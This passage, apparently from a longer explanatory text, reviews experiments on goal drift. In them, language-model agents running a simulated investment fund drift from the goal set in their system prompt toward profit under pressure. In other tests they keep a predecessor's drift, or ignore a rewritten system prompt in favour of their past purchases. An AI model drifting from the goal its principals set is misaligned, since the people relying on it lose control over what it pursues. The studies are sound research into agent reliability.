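Some agents fail even when the right goal is in their context. Thoughtworks' *Context rot in AI agents* reports that Chroma tested 18 language models in 2025 and found that their performance declined as the context grew, even on controlled tasks. It gives the example of a coding agent that retried failed approaches and overlooked earlier constraints, although all of this information was still in its context. This could be a retrieval failure, in which the model does not pick out the relevant line, or a policy failure, in which it finds the line but does not act on it. The two are hard to tell apart from the agent's behavior alone.

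Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to find the cause. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The goal stayed in the system prompt, the text at the start of the context, throughout. Over many simulated quarters, the agents also received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, maximising profit, but never ordered them to change. Other runs swapped the two goals.

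The researchers measured goal drift as the fall, under pressure, in the share of available money that an agent invested in stocks that suited its goal. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift was 0.2. They averaged over 20 runs. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models' drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", and that they should ignore the other, greatly reduced the drift.

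In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit first, as a means to its emissions goal, and to return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. In general, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

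Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the goal had become too distant in the text. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that distance was not the main cause. They then restored the messages to the agent and replaced only its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, so the agents may have been continuing a pattern in their own past behaviour. Few of the correlations behind this explanation were statistically significant, so the researchers regard it as only suggestive.

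This evidence suggests that the agents failed mostly because of their policy, since the goal was in context and distance did not matter much. But when the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with the system prompt. In those runs it may have failed to retrieve the goal from its context.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models drifted very little over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted. Each newer model then took over with the whole transcript in its context and the original goal still in the system prompt.

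Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before they answer typically identified the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a longer test that also involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 returned to the right goal every time. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited from their predecessor. Agents that could name their goal but failed to carry it out had retrieved it, so their failures were failures of policy.

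Part of the drift came instead from an incomplete written goal. An earlier version of the prompt did not say that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini fell short under that prompt and followed the goal perfectly once the researchers added the requirement. The omission counts as a storage failure by the people who wrote the goal.

To check whether drift comes from a general weakness in obeying the system prompt, Menon and colleagues also added a user message that openly contradicted the prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did next best, although it was among the models most prone to drift. Most models recovered from a drifting predecessor much better when they had to order the queue in an emergency room, with insured patients first, than they had with the fund.

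One test closely resembles swapping the lamp agent's strip. After a model had managed the fund for profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. They left the rest of the transcript unchanged, and the messages that followed pressed for profit. The GPT and Gemini models followed the new text immediately, as a lamp controller would have. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit.

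For those two models, the tape carried a goal in the purchase history as well as in the system prompt. The context still held 15 quarters of purchases made for profit, and the models continued the pattern. A controller can treat a transcript of an agent's past actions as an instruction. The model's weights determine which text prevails, just as the lamp controller's table determines what a 1 means. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal, although its context also held 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking.
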